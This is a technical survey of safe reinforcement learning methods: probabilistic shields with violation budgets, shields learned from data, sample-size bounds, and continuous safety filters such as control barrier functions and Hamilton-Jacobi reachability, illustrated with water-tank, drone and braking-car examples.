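The drone's *violation budget* is the probability of failure that it may still incur. At the third crossing, the budget is 0.28%, far below the 5% risk of crossing, so the shield does not let the drone cross with certainty. If the drone does not cross, the total risk stays at 9.75%. It may still cross at random with a probability of about 5.5%, which would cause the last 25 crashes and bring the total to exactly 10%.

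Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this construction for MDPs with known transition probabilities. They add the budget $q$ to the state, so the agent's policy can depend on it. At each step, the agent chooses a probability $\pi(a)$ for each action and a new budget $q'(s')$ for each state it might reach. The choice must satisfy two conditions:

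$$\sum_a \pi(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \le q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q'(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is the minimal probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s'$, or a slight overestimate of it, and equals 1 if $s'$ is unsafe. At the first crossing, the first condition becomes $0.05 \times 1 + 0.95\,q' \le 0.10$, which gives $q' \le 0.0526$.

Their main theorem is that every policy in this enlarged MDP reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $p$, the initial budget. The expected budget never rises above $p$, and the budget is 1 after a failure, so the probability of failure can't exceed $p$. This bound holds for the whole episode, whatever its length, without a fixed horizon. The second condition ensures that the safest action is always within the budget, so the shield needs no fallback. If even the safest policy's probability of failure exceeds the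 operator's limit at the start, the shield can't be built and the operator has to loosen the limit.

The budget resembles the allowance that Chow and colleagues attach to each state but, unlike the allowance, it can differ between visits to the same state because it also reflects the risks taken on the way there. This extra information lets the shield keep the best safe policy available. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ is exact, the best policy in the enlarged MDP earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one. If $\beta$ is an overestimate, the loss in reward shrinks to zero as the estimate improves, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit.

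The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with limits on the probability of failure between 0.1% and 5% per episode. The agent learned with PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In one task, it had to cross a grid with lava while each move had a 4% chance of going in the wrong direction. In the largest task, it collected coins in a Pacman maze with a ghost. The safety model for this task left out the coins and still had over 100,000 states.

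The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training on every task. It also earned clearly more reward than CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, which seemed to learn the constraint but not how to earn much under such strict limits. However, only the shielded agent had a model of the risks. It usually learned slightly more slowly than an unshielded agent, and much more slowly on the lava tasks, where the unshielded agent could ignore the danger and go straight to the goal.

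The limit applies to each episode separately, so a limit of 1% still allows up to 20 failures on average in 2,000 training episodes.

The guarantee also depends on accurate probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) found that shields built on simple estimates often missed the safety threshold when data were limited. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) studies how to update the estimates during training. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a budget of expected cost without a model, but its bound depends on the accuracy of a learned cost critic.

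### Why the agent has to declare its plan

A worst-case shield is both correct and minimally interfering. But Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of failure, there are systems in which no shield that sees only the history and the proposed action can be both.

In their counterexample, wind carries a drone into the left or the right yard with equal probability. In either yard, the drone can land safely or fly into a wall, and the probability of a crash may be at most 50%. A policy that flies into the wall in only one yard, whichever it is, stays within this limit. A shield that never interferes with such policies must therefore allow the drone to fly into the wall in both yards. Under that shield, an agent can do so in both and crash with certainty.

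The violation budget avoids this problem because the agent must divide the budget between the yards before the wind determines the outcome. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, or the reverse, but it can't assign 1 to both. This makes learning more complicated, since the agent must learn to choose budgets as well as actions.

For agents that only propose actions, Heck and colleagues build up a list of permitted risks. At first, their shield allows only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds each risky choice it blocked to the list if the list's total risk stays within the limit. The order matters because a useless risk added early can use up room that a useful one needs later. The shield has to wait until the episode ends because, if it approved risks immediately, it would approve the wall in whichever yard the drone landed, and the drone would always crash.

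In one test, an agent managed a device's power supply under a failure limit of 1%. With a shield that checked each decision against a fixed margin, it failed 47.9% of the time, the same as with no shield. With the new shield, it failed about 1% of the time. In a drone task with a 20% limit on crash probability, a worst-case shield allowed only 16% of a reckless agent's choices, while the new shield allowed 73% and kept the crash probability just under the limit.

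### Computing the shield during execution

The shields described so far need the risk of every action in every state before training starts. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) instead calculate risks while the agent is running, and only for states it may soon reach. In their example, a service robot driving along a corridor has no decision to make until the next junction. While the robot drives, the shield works out where other robots might be when it reaches the junction, builds a small MDP of the steps after that, and computes the risk of each turn. If another robot commits to a direction in the meantime, the shield can update its results.

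The method has no guaranteed maximum computation time, so the robot may reach the junction before the shield has finished. It then has to wait, which a car on a motorway couldn't do. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the average time between decisions exceeds the average computation time.

They tested the online shield on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers at crossings and must not hit either snake. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps the slowest took about three seconds, and the time grew exponentially from there. Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a similar game with a horizon of 10. An agent trained and run with the online shield won 96 of 100 games, while an agent that never had a shield won 54.

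Könighofer and colleagues also tested what happens when the shield is removed after training, using an agent rewarded for risky attempts to cut off its opponent. Over 1,000 games without a shield, the agent trained without one won 870, and the agent trained with one won 698. Penalising the second agent for every blocked action during training raised its wins to 776. With a strict shield in place, all the agents won between 906 and 925 games. In simulations by Carr and colleagues, agents stayed safe after their shields were removed, so the effect of removing a shield depends on the task, and an operator can't count on an agent staying safe without one.

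## Shields learned from data during training

Every shield described so far depends on a model supplied before training. Without one, the agent can estimate a model from data. But the data have to come from the machine, and collecting them without a shield is the unsafe exploration that the shield was meant to prevent. Methods that learn a shield during training therefore start with a poor shield, or none, and improve it as data accumulate. The number of accidents in the meantime depends largely on what the engineers know at the start.

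### From a log to a shield

*Dynamic shielding* needs a safety requirement but no model of the system (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022, *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*). The learner records each step as the agent's action, the environment's response and a label for the result. For the tank, the response is the inflow and outflow during that second, which flow meters can measure, and the label is "low", "safe" or "high".

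The algorithm first arranges these records in a *prefix tree*. The root is the start of an episode, and each branch is a possible next step. Two episodes that begin with the same ten steps share their first ten branches and then separate. Each node stands for one exact history, so the tree can't be used to predict what follows a new one. If opening the valve at 95 litres caused a flood the day before, an agent that reaches 95 litres by an unfamiliar route is still at a new node, with no record of the flood.

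The algorithm then merges nodes that seem to represent the same state of the system, which turns the tree into an automaton. It uses a variant of RPNI, a standard method for learning automata from examples. RPNI merges two nodes unless, in the records, the same steps from each led to different labels. After a merger, the automaton predicts that whatever followed one history can also follow the other. If opening the valve after the first history led to a flood, the shield also blocks it after the second, even though the agent has never tried it there.

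Early in training, RPNI merges too many nodes because few records could contradict a merger. Suppose the valve stayed closed for five seconds at 95 litres in one episode and at 50 litres in another, and every label was "safe". If the agent has opened the valve at 95 litres and caused a flood, but has never opened it at 50, RPNI may merge the two nodes. The shield would then forbid opening the valve at 50 litres. Waga and colleagues therefore allow a merger only if the records contain the same sequence of steps and labels after both nodes, and that sequence is longer than a threshold. The threshold is high while episodes are short and usually falls during training. This makes wrong mergers rarer but can't rule them out, since even ten seconds with the valve closed produce the same labels at 95 litres as at 50.

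The automaton still has gaps where the agent hasn't tried an action. Waga and colleagues count every unrecorded outcome as safe, so the shield blocks an action only if some recorded response to it leads to an unsafe or dangerous state. The usual construction would block untried actions because they have no recorded safe outcome, and the agent would never try anything new. The algorithm computes the shield by solving the same two-player game as for a given model, and repeats the whole procedure regularly as new records arrive.

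Dynamic shielding treats untried actions as safe, so the agent will press the boost button from the two-tank argument. The shield can prevent repeats of an earlier accident, and new accidents similar enough to an earlier one for the algorithm to merge them, but it can't prevent the first accident of each kind.

Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned automaton includes all the behaviour of the real system. RPNI finds a correct automaton if the data contain certain informative sequences, but the shield may stop the agent from ever producing some of them. They argue that this doesn't reduce safety in the long run, because if the agent eventually tries every allowed action and episodes are long enough to reach every state, the data will be enough to identify which allowed actions are unsafe. The guarantee therefore holds only in the limit, with no bound on the number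 of violations before then.

It also requires a system that is deterministic once the actions of the agent and the environment are fixed. A valve that sometimes sticks doesn't meet this condition unless a sensor reports the fault. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) describes a similar loop for systems with random behaviour. The agent explores under the current shield, an algorithm learns an MDP from the recorded episodes, and the next shield is built from that MDP.

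### Seven benchmarks

Waga and colleagues compared dynamic shielding with unprotected learning and with an older method, safe padding, on seven simulated tasks, training 30 agents per method on each. Dynamic shielding had the fewest episodes with violations on all seven, but the size of the improvement varied a lot. In a car racing game, the number of episodes in which the car left the road and kept spinning fell by about 77%, from 180 to about 40. In a five-by-five grid, where a robot had to avoid the walls and a randomly moving second robot, violations fell only from 6,996 episodes to 5,623.

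One likely reason for the difference is that in the racing game, the car often leaves the road before it spins. The tests counted only spins as violations, but the shield was required to prevent the car from staying off the road for several steps in a row. Leaving the road is harmless in itself, so the shield could learn from harmless mistakes. In the grid, the first sign of trouble is the collision. The operator of a water tank could create a similar early warning by requiring the shield to keep the level below 90 litres.

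The shields usually improved the final controllers too. In a task where a taxi could break down when it hit a wall, the share of test episodes without a breakdown rose from 57% to 100%. But in the grid world, the share of safe episodes fell from 80% to 73%, and the average reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues think the shield generalised too far and blocked useful exploration. The method also added as much as two and a half hours to a training run.

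### Recognising hazards in advance

In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020) give their agent a rough belief about the effects of its own moves and the ability to recognise hazards from a distance, so it doesn't need an accident to discover them. The agent uses both to calculate the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next few steps, and it avoids any action for which this probability is too high.

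In an unfamiliar state, the agent looks as far ahead as it can and considers only the safest action. As it visits the state more often, it looks less far ahead and considers more actions. The states and actions it currently accepts form its *safe padding*, which grows as the agent learns.

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested safe padding on a robot that had to cross a narrow bridge in a slippery grid. The robot's initial belief was that its moves always succeeded, but 15% of them took it to a random cell nearby. Safe padding reduced the share of the 500 training episodes that ended in an unsafe state from 36.48% to zero. In a Pacman game with over 80,000 states, it reduced the failure rate over 20,000 episodes from 52.69% to 10.77%, which left more than 2,000 failures. The perfect result on the grid is partly due to tuning, because the researchers chose the risk limit and the range of vision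 to suit that grid. They recommend more conservative settings for an unknown environment.

Safe padding did worse in the tests by Waga and colleagues, where the agents had no such prior knowledge. In the grid world with two robots, it led to 7,322 episodes with violations, more than with no protection. Waga and colleagues give two reasons. Safe padding learns about each state separately, so it doesn't use an accident in one state to avoid similar ones. It also treats a state as safe only if every action there is safe, so it often finds no acceptable action, and the agent then explores unprotected.

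Camera images make the problem harder because the agent almost never sees the same image twice. In *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, He, León and Belardinelli (2021) train a neural network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and to predict how this state changes. Another network learns to recognise latent states that violate the requirement. Before each action, their *latent shield* uses the learned model to simulate several possible futures, typically 10 or 20. If too many of them contain a violation, the shield looks for another action. If it finds none that seems safe, it picks an action at random.

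An untrained network might classify every state as unsafe and stop the agent from collecting the data that would correct the network. He et al. therefore leave the shield off at first. In their grid experiments, it was off for the first ten episodes, then on in every third episode, later in every second, and in every episode after the 30th. This schedule improved the reward during training, but it leaves the agent unprotected at the start, when it has had the least training.

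On a fixed grid, the latent shield reduced violations during training from 2,306 to 1,262. When the layout changed between episodes, it reduced them only from 15,309 to 14,018. A shield that looked ahead in the real simulator allowed no violations in either case, so the latent shield's remaining violations came from having to learn its model. He and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and accept that the agent has to visit unsafe states to learn what they are. The agent with the perfect shield also learned a less accurate model of the environment, possibly because it had never seen a violation. For continuous motion, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a statistical model instead of the neural network.

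### Known transitions, unknown probabilities

Engineers often know which outcomes are possible but not how likely each one is. Brorholt and colleagues assume this in *adaptive probabilistic shielding*, which starts with the graph of the MDP, showing the states that can follow each action, and estimates the probabilities during training. For the tank, the graph shows that the level can rise by 0, 1 or 2 litres a second while the valve is open, but not that these three rates are equally likely.

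A single estimate of a probability hides how much data it rests on. An *interval MDP* gives a range for each transition instead. One way to get the range is from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. After $N$ trials of an action, the range around the estimate $\hat p$ is

$$\hat p \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the true value lies outside it.

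A *robust* shield assumes the worst probabilities within the ranges, and an *optimistic* shield assumes the best. In an example by Brorholt and colleagues, the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, so the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

For the tank, opening the valve at 94 litres causes a flood only if the level rises by 2 litres three times in a row. Suppose the agent has observed the open valve for 120 seconds, and the level rose by 2 litres in a third of them. At 95% confidence, the probability of such a rise is between 21% and 46%. The risk of a flood is the cube of this probability, so it lies between 0.9% and 9.6%. If the limit is 5%, the robust shield keeps the valve closed. After about 1,500 seconds, the upper end of the range for a rise drops to 36.8%. The upper end for a flood is then 5%, so the robust shield allows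 the agent to open the valve.

The number of floods during data collection depends heavily on where the agent collects these data. If the engineers know that the flow doesn't depend on the water level, the agent can collect them all at around 50 litres, where nothing can go wrong. But Brorholt and colleagues estimate the probabilities for each state separately, so the agent would also need data from 98 litres with one second left to wait, where a third of the observations are floods. With 1,500 observations per state, that state alone would produce about 500 floods.

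### Leaving the shield on purpose

At the start of training, the ranges are so wide that a robust shield rates every action as too risky. It then allows only the actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. Data accumulate along the routes that the shield permits, narrowing the ranges there. Elsewhere the ranges stay wide, so the shield keeps blocking unfamiliar actions, even safe ones.

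Brorholt and colleagues address this by letting the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and pick at random from all the actions. Agents that always had to follow the shield missed better routes in two of the five test environments. But a 100-step episode has an over 99% chance of including at least one unshielded step, so the shield can't guarantee safety during training, even if its model is correct.

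The tests used five simulated environments, with 100 repetitions of each setting. The shield's effect was clear in two of them. At the "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of an accident at every step. In "gravity", it collects rewards near a gravity well and must not crash into it. All agents lost reward for violations during training, but the final policies of the unshielded agents still failed in 40.1% of episodes at the crossroads and 99.2% in gravity, because the rewards outweighed the penalties. With the standard adaptive shield, which was robust and updated every 1,000 episodes, the failure rates were 0% and about 4%. The average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12 at the crossroads and from 30.35 to about 8 in gravity.

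In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield given the true probabilities. An aircraft that had to avoid a randomly moving second plane was harder to protect. Its final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes, although the limit was 5% per decision. The standard version of the shield uses probability ranges that shrink quickly but have no statistical guarantee. In this environment, the shield mostly had to fall back on the least risky actions. Robust shields weren't always safer than optimistic ones here, because they kept the agent on the first tolerable route it found.

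The shield's horizon also made a large difference. At the crossroads, shields that looked 75 steps ahead or less didn't help at all, and the final policy still failed in 40.1% of episodes. With a horizon of 100 steps, the length of the road, the failure rate was zero. In gravity, the change was more gradual:

| Horizon in steps | Final failure rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
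| 25 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

An operator who doesn't know how long a danger can take to develop has no obvious way to choose the horizon in advance.

### A shield for every plausible model

In their 2026 paper on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the probability of failure over a whole episode. They use a *robust MDP*, in which each action has a set of possible probability distributions over the next state. An interval MDP is the special case in which a range for each transition probability defines the set. They model the problem as a game between the agent, which chooses actions, and an imaginary adversary, which chooses probabilities from the sets. Their shield extends the violation-budget approach so that the agent must stay within its budget whatever the adversary chooses.

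The shield is provably *sound*, meaning that every policy it permits keeps the failure probability within the limit, whatever the adversary does. Under some further conditions, it is also *optimal*, meaning that for any policy that is safe against every adversary, the shield permits one that earns at least as much reward, apart from an error that disappears when the shield's bounds on future risk are exact.

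If the sets contain the true probabilities, soundness carries over to the real system. With little data, however, the shield may block a policy that is safe on the real machine but unsafe in another model that fits the data. As the sets shrink, the best permitted policy approaches the best safe one.

The experiments used a confidence level of 95%, so the sets may miss the true probabilities in up to 5% of cases. When they do, the failure probability has no proven limit in any episode, because all episodes use the same shield, and running more episodes doesn't average the error out.

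Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also consider systems whose graph is unknown. No finite number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible, because it may be very rare. They therefore assume a minimum probability for every transition that can occur. If this minimum is 1%, no other outcome is possible once the data show that an action's known outcomes have a total probability above 99%. Somebody still has to know the minimum, and 1% would be hard to justify for a rare mechanical fault.

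The method is better described as a safe way to use existing data than as a way to collect them, because the theorems don't require the data to be collected safely. In the experiments, a simulator provided between 10 and 20,000 transitions for every action in every state before the shield existed, including the most dangerous actions in the most dangerous states. Collecting 20,000 samples of just one action in each of the Pacman task's 4,624 safety-relevant states would take almost three years on a real machine at one sample per second.

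In six simulated environments, the robust shields met their safety limits. With few samples, the reward was low, and in one version of Pacman the sets were at first too large for any shield to exist. With more samples, the reward came close to that of a shield with the true model. The evidence for safety comes mainly from the theorems, because these tests are a weak check. The permitted failure probability was 50% in four of the six environments. In the strictest, it was 1%, but each setting had only 45 evaluation episodes, 15 for each of three training runs. A policy that failed 5% of the time would have a 10% chance of completing all 45 without a failure.

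### Records from past operation

Many machines have run for years under a human operator or a simple controller, and their logs provide data without new accidents. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from a fixed set of such records. They assume that the transition graph and the unsafe states are known, use Hoeffding's inequality to build an interval MDP, and block every action whose worst-case risk is too high.

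The new policy also comes entirely from the records. The main learning algorithm Galesloot and colleagues use changes the old policy only where the records contain enough examples, and otherwise copies it. Because the old policy may be unsafe, they apply the shield to it first, so the algorithm never copies an action that the shield blocks. They prove that, with a chosen confidence level (90% in their tests), every action the shield allows meets the risk limit on the real system. Like the adaptive shield, theirs limits the risk from the current state onwards and ignores risks already taken.

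The experiments covered four benchmarks, each run 1,000 times. Shields helped most when data were scarce. In the largest task, a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of runs with a shield earned more reward than the average run without one, at every dataset size.

The guarantee requires that every state has at least one action with an acceptable worst-case risk. With sparse data, the ranges may be too wide for this. The shield then allows the actions that exceed the risk limit by the least, and the guarantee no longer applies. Knowing the graph reduces the need for data, because an action is safe whatever the probabilities are if none of the states that can follow it is dangerous. For the tank, this covers most actions at moderate water levels. Near the upper and lower limits, the shield needs records of risky actions being taken.

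### How many trials certainty takes

Suppose an operator wants to be 99.9% confident that an action fails less than 5% of the time, and it has never failed so far. The observed failure rate is zero, so the upper end of Hoeffding's range is $\sqrt{\ln(2/0.001)/2N}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$N = \frac{\ln 2000}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 1{,}520.$$

An exact calculation needs far fewer trials. If the true failure rate were 5% or more, the probability of $N$ trials without a failure would be at most $0.95^N$. This falls to 0.001 at

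$$N = \frac{\ln 0.001}{\ln 0.95} \approx 135.$$

A small part of the difference arises because Hoeffding's range also has a lower end, which the operator doesn't need. Without it, the number is about 1,380. The rest arises because the inequality has to hold for any failure rate, including 50%, where results vary most from one set of trials to the next. Rare failures vary much less, and the exact calculation takes advantage of this. The gap widens as the requirement gets stricter:

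| Failure rate to rule out | Trials by Hoeffding's inequality | Trials by exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,520 | 135 |
| 1% | 38,000 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 3.8 million | 6,905 |

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use exact intervals. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality because it is simple, and note that tighter methods exist. For a shield learning on a real machine, a tighter method can reduce the number of risky trials by a factor of ten or more.

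Raising the confidence takes comparatively few extra samples. Going from 99.9% to 99.9999% only doubles the exact number, from 135 to 270. This helps because all of a shield's ranges must be right at once, so each one must hold with much higher confidence than the shield as a whole.

If one trial fails, the number needed to rule out a 5% failure rate rises from 135 to 181. If the action really fails 4% of the time, it meets the requirement, but it takes about 4,400 trials to show that the rate is below 5%, and about 176 of them will fail. Unless the trials take place in a simulator, those failures are real accidents.

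## Safety filters for continuous dynamics

Engineers compute a shield by working through a finite list of states, but a car's position and speed are real numbers, so it has infinitely many states. Rounding to a grid solved this problem for the water tank, whose level can change in only a few ways each second. For most machines, engineers would have to work out where every point in a grid cell can go. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues note in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) that this problem is undecidable for some nonlinear equations of motion, meaning that no algorithm solves every case. The number of cells also multiplies with every added variable. Ten variables describe a drone's position, velocity and orientation, so a grid with 100 values for each has $10^{20}$ cells.

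A *safety filter* usually uses formulas instead of the list. It changes the learner's proposed control input, such as a braking force or a motor torque, only as much as needed to keep the system safe.

### Invariant sets and the braking car

A set of states is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, some available control keeps the system in the set forever. The largest control invariant set that contains no unsafe state is the continuous counterpart of the winning region. A smaller such set still gives a valid filter, but a more cautious one.

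Suppose a car drives towards a wall at speed $v$, and its brakes can slow it by at most $b$. It needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop, so it is safe if this is at most the distance $d$ to the wall. At 20 m/s, with brakes that manage 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres. A car 24 metres away at that speed hasn't hit anything yet, but it is in a dangerous state. The margin is

$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

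and the safe set consists of the states where $h \ge 0$.

Proving that this set is control invariant seems to require checking every possible drive. As Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, explain, Nagumo's theorem reduces the work to the edge of the set. For a smooth $h$ whose slope isn't zero there, the set is control invariant exactly when, at every state with $h = 0$, some control keeps $h$ from falling. If the car accelerates at rate $a$, its margin changes at the rate

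$$\dot h = -v - \frac{v\,a}{b}.$$

Full braking ($a = -b$) makes this zero. The car then moves along the edge of the set and stops exactly at the wall. The simpler set $d \ge 0$ fails the test because a car that reaches the wall while still moving leaves the set however hard it brakes.

### Barrier functions

Nagumo's condition covers only the edge and doesn't determine how the car should approach it. A filter could demand that the margin never shrink, but Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, call this too restrictive. The car would have to brake fully from the start, since any weaker braking reduces its margin. A *control barrier function* is a margin $h$ for which some control always satisfies the milder condition

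$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

with $\alpha$ a positive number. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. For the car, this caps the acceleration at $b(\alpha h/v - 1)$. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the caps are:

| Distance to the wall (m) | Margin (m) | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 45 | 20 | 0 |
| 35 | 10 | −4 |
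| 25 | 0 | −8 |

A larger $\alpha$ lets the car brake later and harder.

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, apply the idea to a learner that acts in time steps. Their condition concerns the next state,

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),$$

so each step may use up at most a fraction $\eta$ of the margin. At every step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the correction $a$ to the learner's action:

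$$\min_{a,\,\varepsilon \ge 0}\ \|a\| + K\varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t) - \varepsilon.$$

If the learner's action already meets the condition, the correction is zero. The slack $\varepsilon$ lets the filter return an action even when the motors are too weak to meet the condition. The penalty $K$ on the slack can be as high as $10^{12}$, so the filter uses it only as a last resort.

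The filter needs a model of the dynamics, a range for the model's error, and a valid barrier function. Cheng and colleagues estimate the error from data during training and design the filter for the worst error in the range. They prove that the system stays in the safe set with probability $1-\delta$ if the filter never needs the slack. The range must contain the true error at every state the machine visits. Their example uses a range of two standard deviations for 95% confidence, which is the usual figure for a single state, so a whole training run would need a wider range.

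They also use only barriers that are linear in the state, which makes the optimisation fast but can make the filter very cautious. For the car, the linear barrier $d - 2.5v$ works at every speed up to 20 m/s. However, it requires 50 metres at 20 m/s, where the car can stop in 25 metres, and 25 metres at 10 m/s, where the car can stop in 6.25 metres.

In one of two simulations, a learner had to balance a pendulum without tilting it by more than 1 radian, using a model that overestimated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. In the other, a learner drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to save fuel while staying at least 2 metres from the cars ahead and behind. Learners with the filter never left the safe set, whereas almost all car trials without it had collisions, even late in training.

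### Disturbance as an opponent

Cheng and colleagues assume that somebody supplies the safe set. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes it. The method starts from a function $l(x)$ that gives the distance to the nearest failure, and negative values for failures themselves. It then solves for

$$V(x) = \max_{u}\,\min_{w}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\, l\big(x(t)\big),$$

the closest the system comes to failure if the controller chooses the inputs $u$ as well as possible and an opponent chooses the disturbances $w$ as badly as possible. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest safe set. This is the safety game again, with continuous moves.

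Without disturbances, $V$ for the car is the margin $d - v^2/2b$. Suppose a downhill slope can reduce the braking by up to 1 m/s². The opponent always chooses the steepest slope, so the car needs $400/14 \approx 28.6$ metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 25.

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) built a filter on this calculation. The learner may do anything inside the safe set, and at the edge the filter imposes the best safe control. The filter needs the equations of motion and, for each state, a bound on the disturbance. They tested it on a real quadrotor that learned to follow a vertical path close to the ground. Although the safety analysis treated the drone as a simple point mass, the drone never crashed while learning, and it backed away when a fan produced a strong wind it hadn't flown in before.

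The sudden switch at the edge has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues warn that a learner that keeps pushing towards the edge can make the control switch rapidly back and forth between the two modes. A filter that checks only at intervals can also miss the edge. If it checks every tenth of a second, it lets a car 25.5 metres from the wall continue at 20 m/s. At the next check the car is 23.5 metres away and can't stop in time. The filter must therefore switch earlier, by at least the distance the car covers between checks.

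The standard method computes $V$ on a grid over the whole state space, so the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### A backup plan at every step

A *predictive safety filter* never computes the whole safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have it search at each step for a plan of $N$ inputs that solves

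$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{learner}}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i \in X,\quad u_i \in U,\quad x_N \in S_f.$$

The sets $X$ and $U$ contain the permitted states and inputs. The terminal set $S_f$ is a small region in which a known controller can keep the machine safe forever. If a valid plan begins with the learner's input, the filter passes that input on. Otherwise, it applies the input closest to the learner's that does begin a valid plan. If the filter finds no plan of full length, the machine follows the rest of the previous plan, which still leads to $S_f$, where the known controller takes over.

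For the car, $S_f$ can be the set of states where the car stands still in front of the wall, and a typical plan is to apply the learner's proposed action for one step and then brake to a halt. With steps of a tenth of a second and $N = 20$, a plan lasts 2 seconds, which is enough to stop from 16 m/s but not from 20 m/s. The filter would therefore keep the car below 16 m/s even with a kilometre of empty road ahead.

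The real machine drifts away from its plan because the model is imperfect. The filter therefore tightens the limits for planned step $i$ by the fraction

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\rho^{\,i/2}}{1-\rho^{\,1/2}},$$

where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the safety margin and $\rho$ measures how quickly feedback control can bring the machine back to its planned path (a smaller $\rho$ means faster). Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the machine stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability. The proof requires a first valid plan, a terminal set with its controller, a machine that feedback can return to its path, and a sufficiently small bound on the model error that holds with that probability.

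The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright, at 180 degrees, without passing 185 degrees. The model came from a little data near the hanging position. The learner succeeded after 8 episodes, or 30 seconds of motion, without breaking a limit, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. With $\rho = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the limits at the end of a 20-step plan are 38% tighter. These settings were chosen by random simulation, which is weaker support than a proof that the theorem's conditions hold.

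Small departures from the assumed model can make the filter's search for a safe plan fail. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem with softened limits. This problem always has a solution, which steers the machine back to states from which the original filter works.

### Grid shields for hybrid systems

Some systems combine smooth motion with sudden changes. A ball falls smoothly and then bounces, and an oil tank fills smoothly until its pump switches off. Engineers call these *hybrid systems*. Formulas for barriers are awkward here because the motion jumps, so Brorholt and colleagues (2023) return to the grid and compute its winning region, the largest set of cells $W$ satisfying

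$$W = \{\,c \text{ contains only safe states, and some action leads from } c \text{ only to cells in } W\,\}.$$

To find where an action leads, the method simulates it from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and records the cells in which it ends, instead of solving the equations. This requires only a simulator, but the sample points can miss a possible transition, so the shield has no proof of safety.

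For a ball that a player must keep bouncing, computing a shield by sampling took 19 minutes on a grid of 3.6 million cells with four sample points per dimension, while a rigorous method took 41 hours on the same grid. An agent acting at random under the sampled shield had no failures in a million episodes, which puts the probability that an episode is safe above 99.999% with 99% confidence. A shield computed on a coarser grid with two sample points per dimension did fail.

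One of their industrial cases closely resembles the water tank. An oil pump must keep the volume in a tank between two limits while consumption varies, and it must stay off for two seconds after switching off. A shield with about a million cells took between half an hour and five and a half hours to compute, depending on the number of sample points. On a grid with half the resolution, the method wrongly classified the starting state as unsafe.

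The opposite error occurred with a voltage converter. On the coarsest grid, the method found a shield when it used two sample points per dimension but not when it used three or four, so the shield existed only because the sparser sampling had missed transitions. The shield still passed a million random test episodes, perhaps because the coarse cells made it cautious.

### What each filter costs

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) compares reachability, barrier and predictive filters by when they do their computation. Reachability filters do nearly all of it before operation, while predictive filters do most of it during operation. The grid shield, like reachability filters, does nearly all of its computation beforehand.

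| Filter | Needed beforehand | Work at each step | More state variables | Main source of excess caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Model, error bound, valid $h$ | Small optimisation | A valid $h$ becomes harder to find | $h$ covers only part of the largest safe set |
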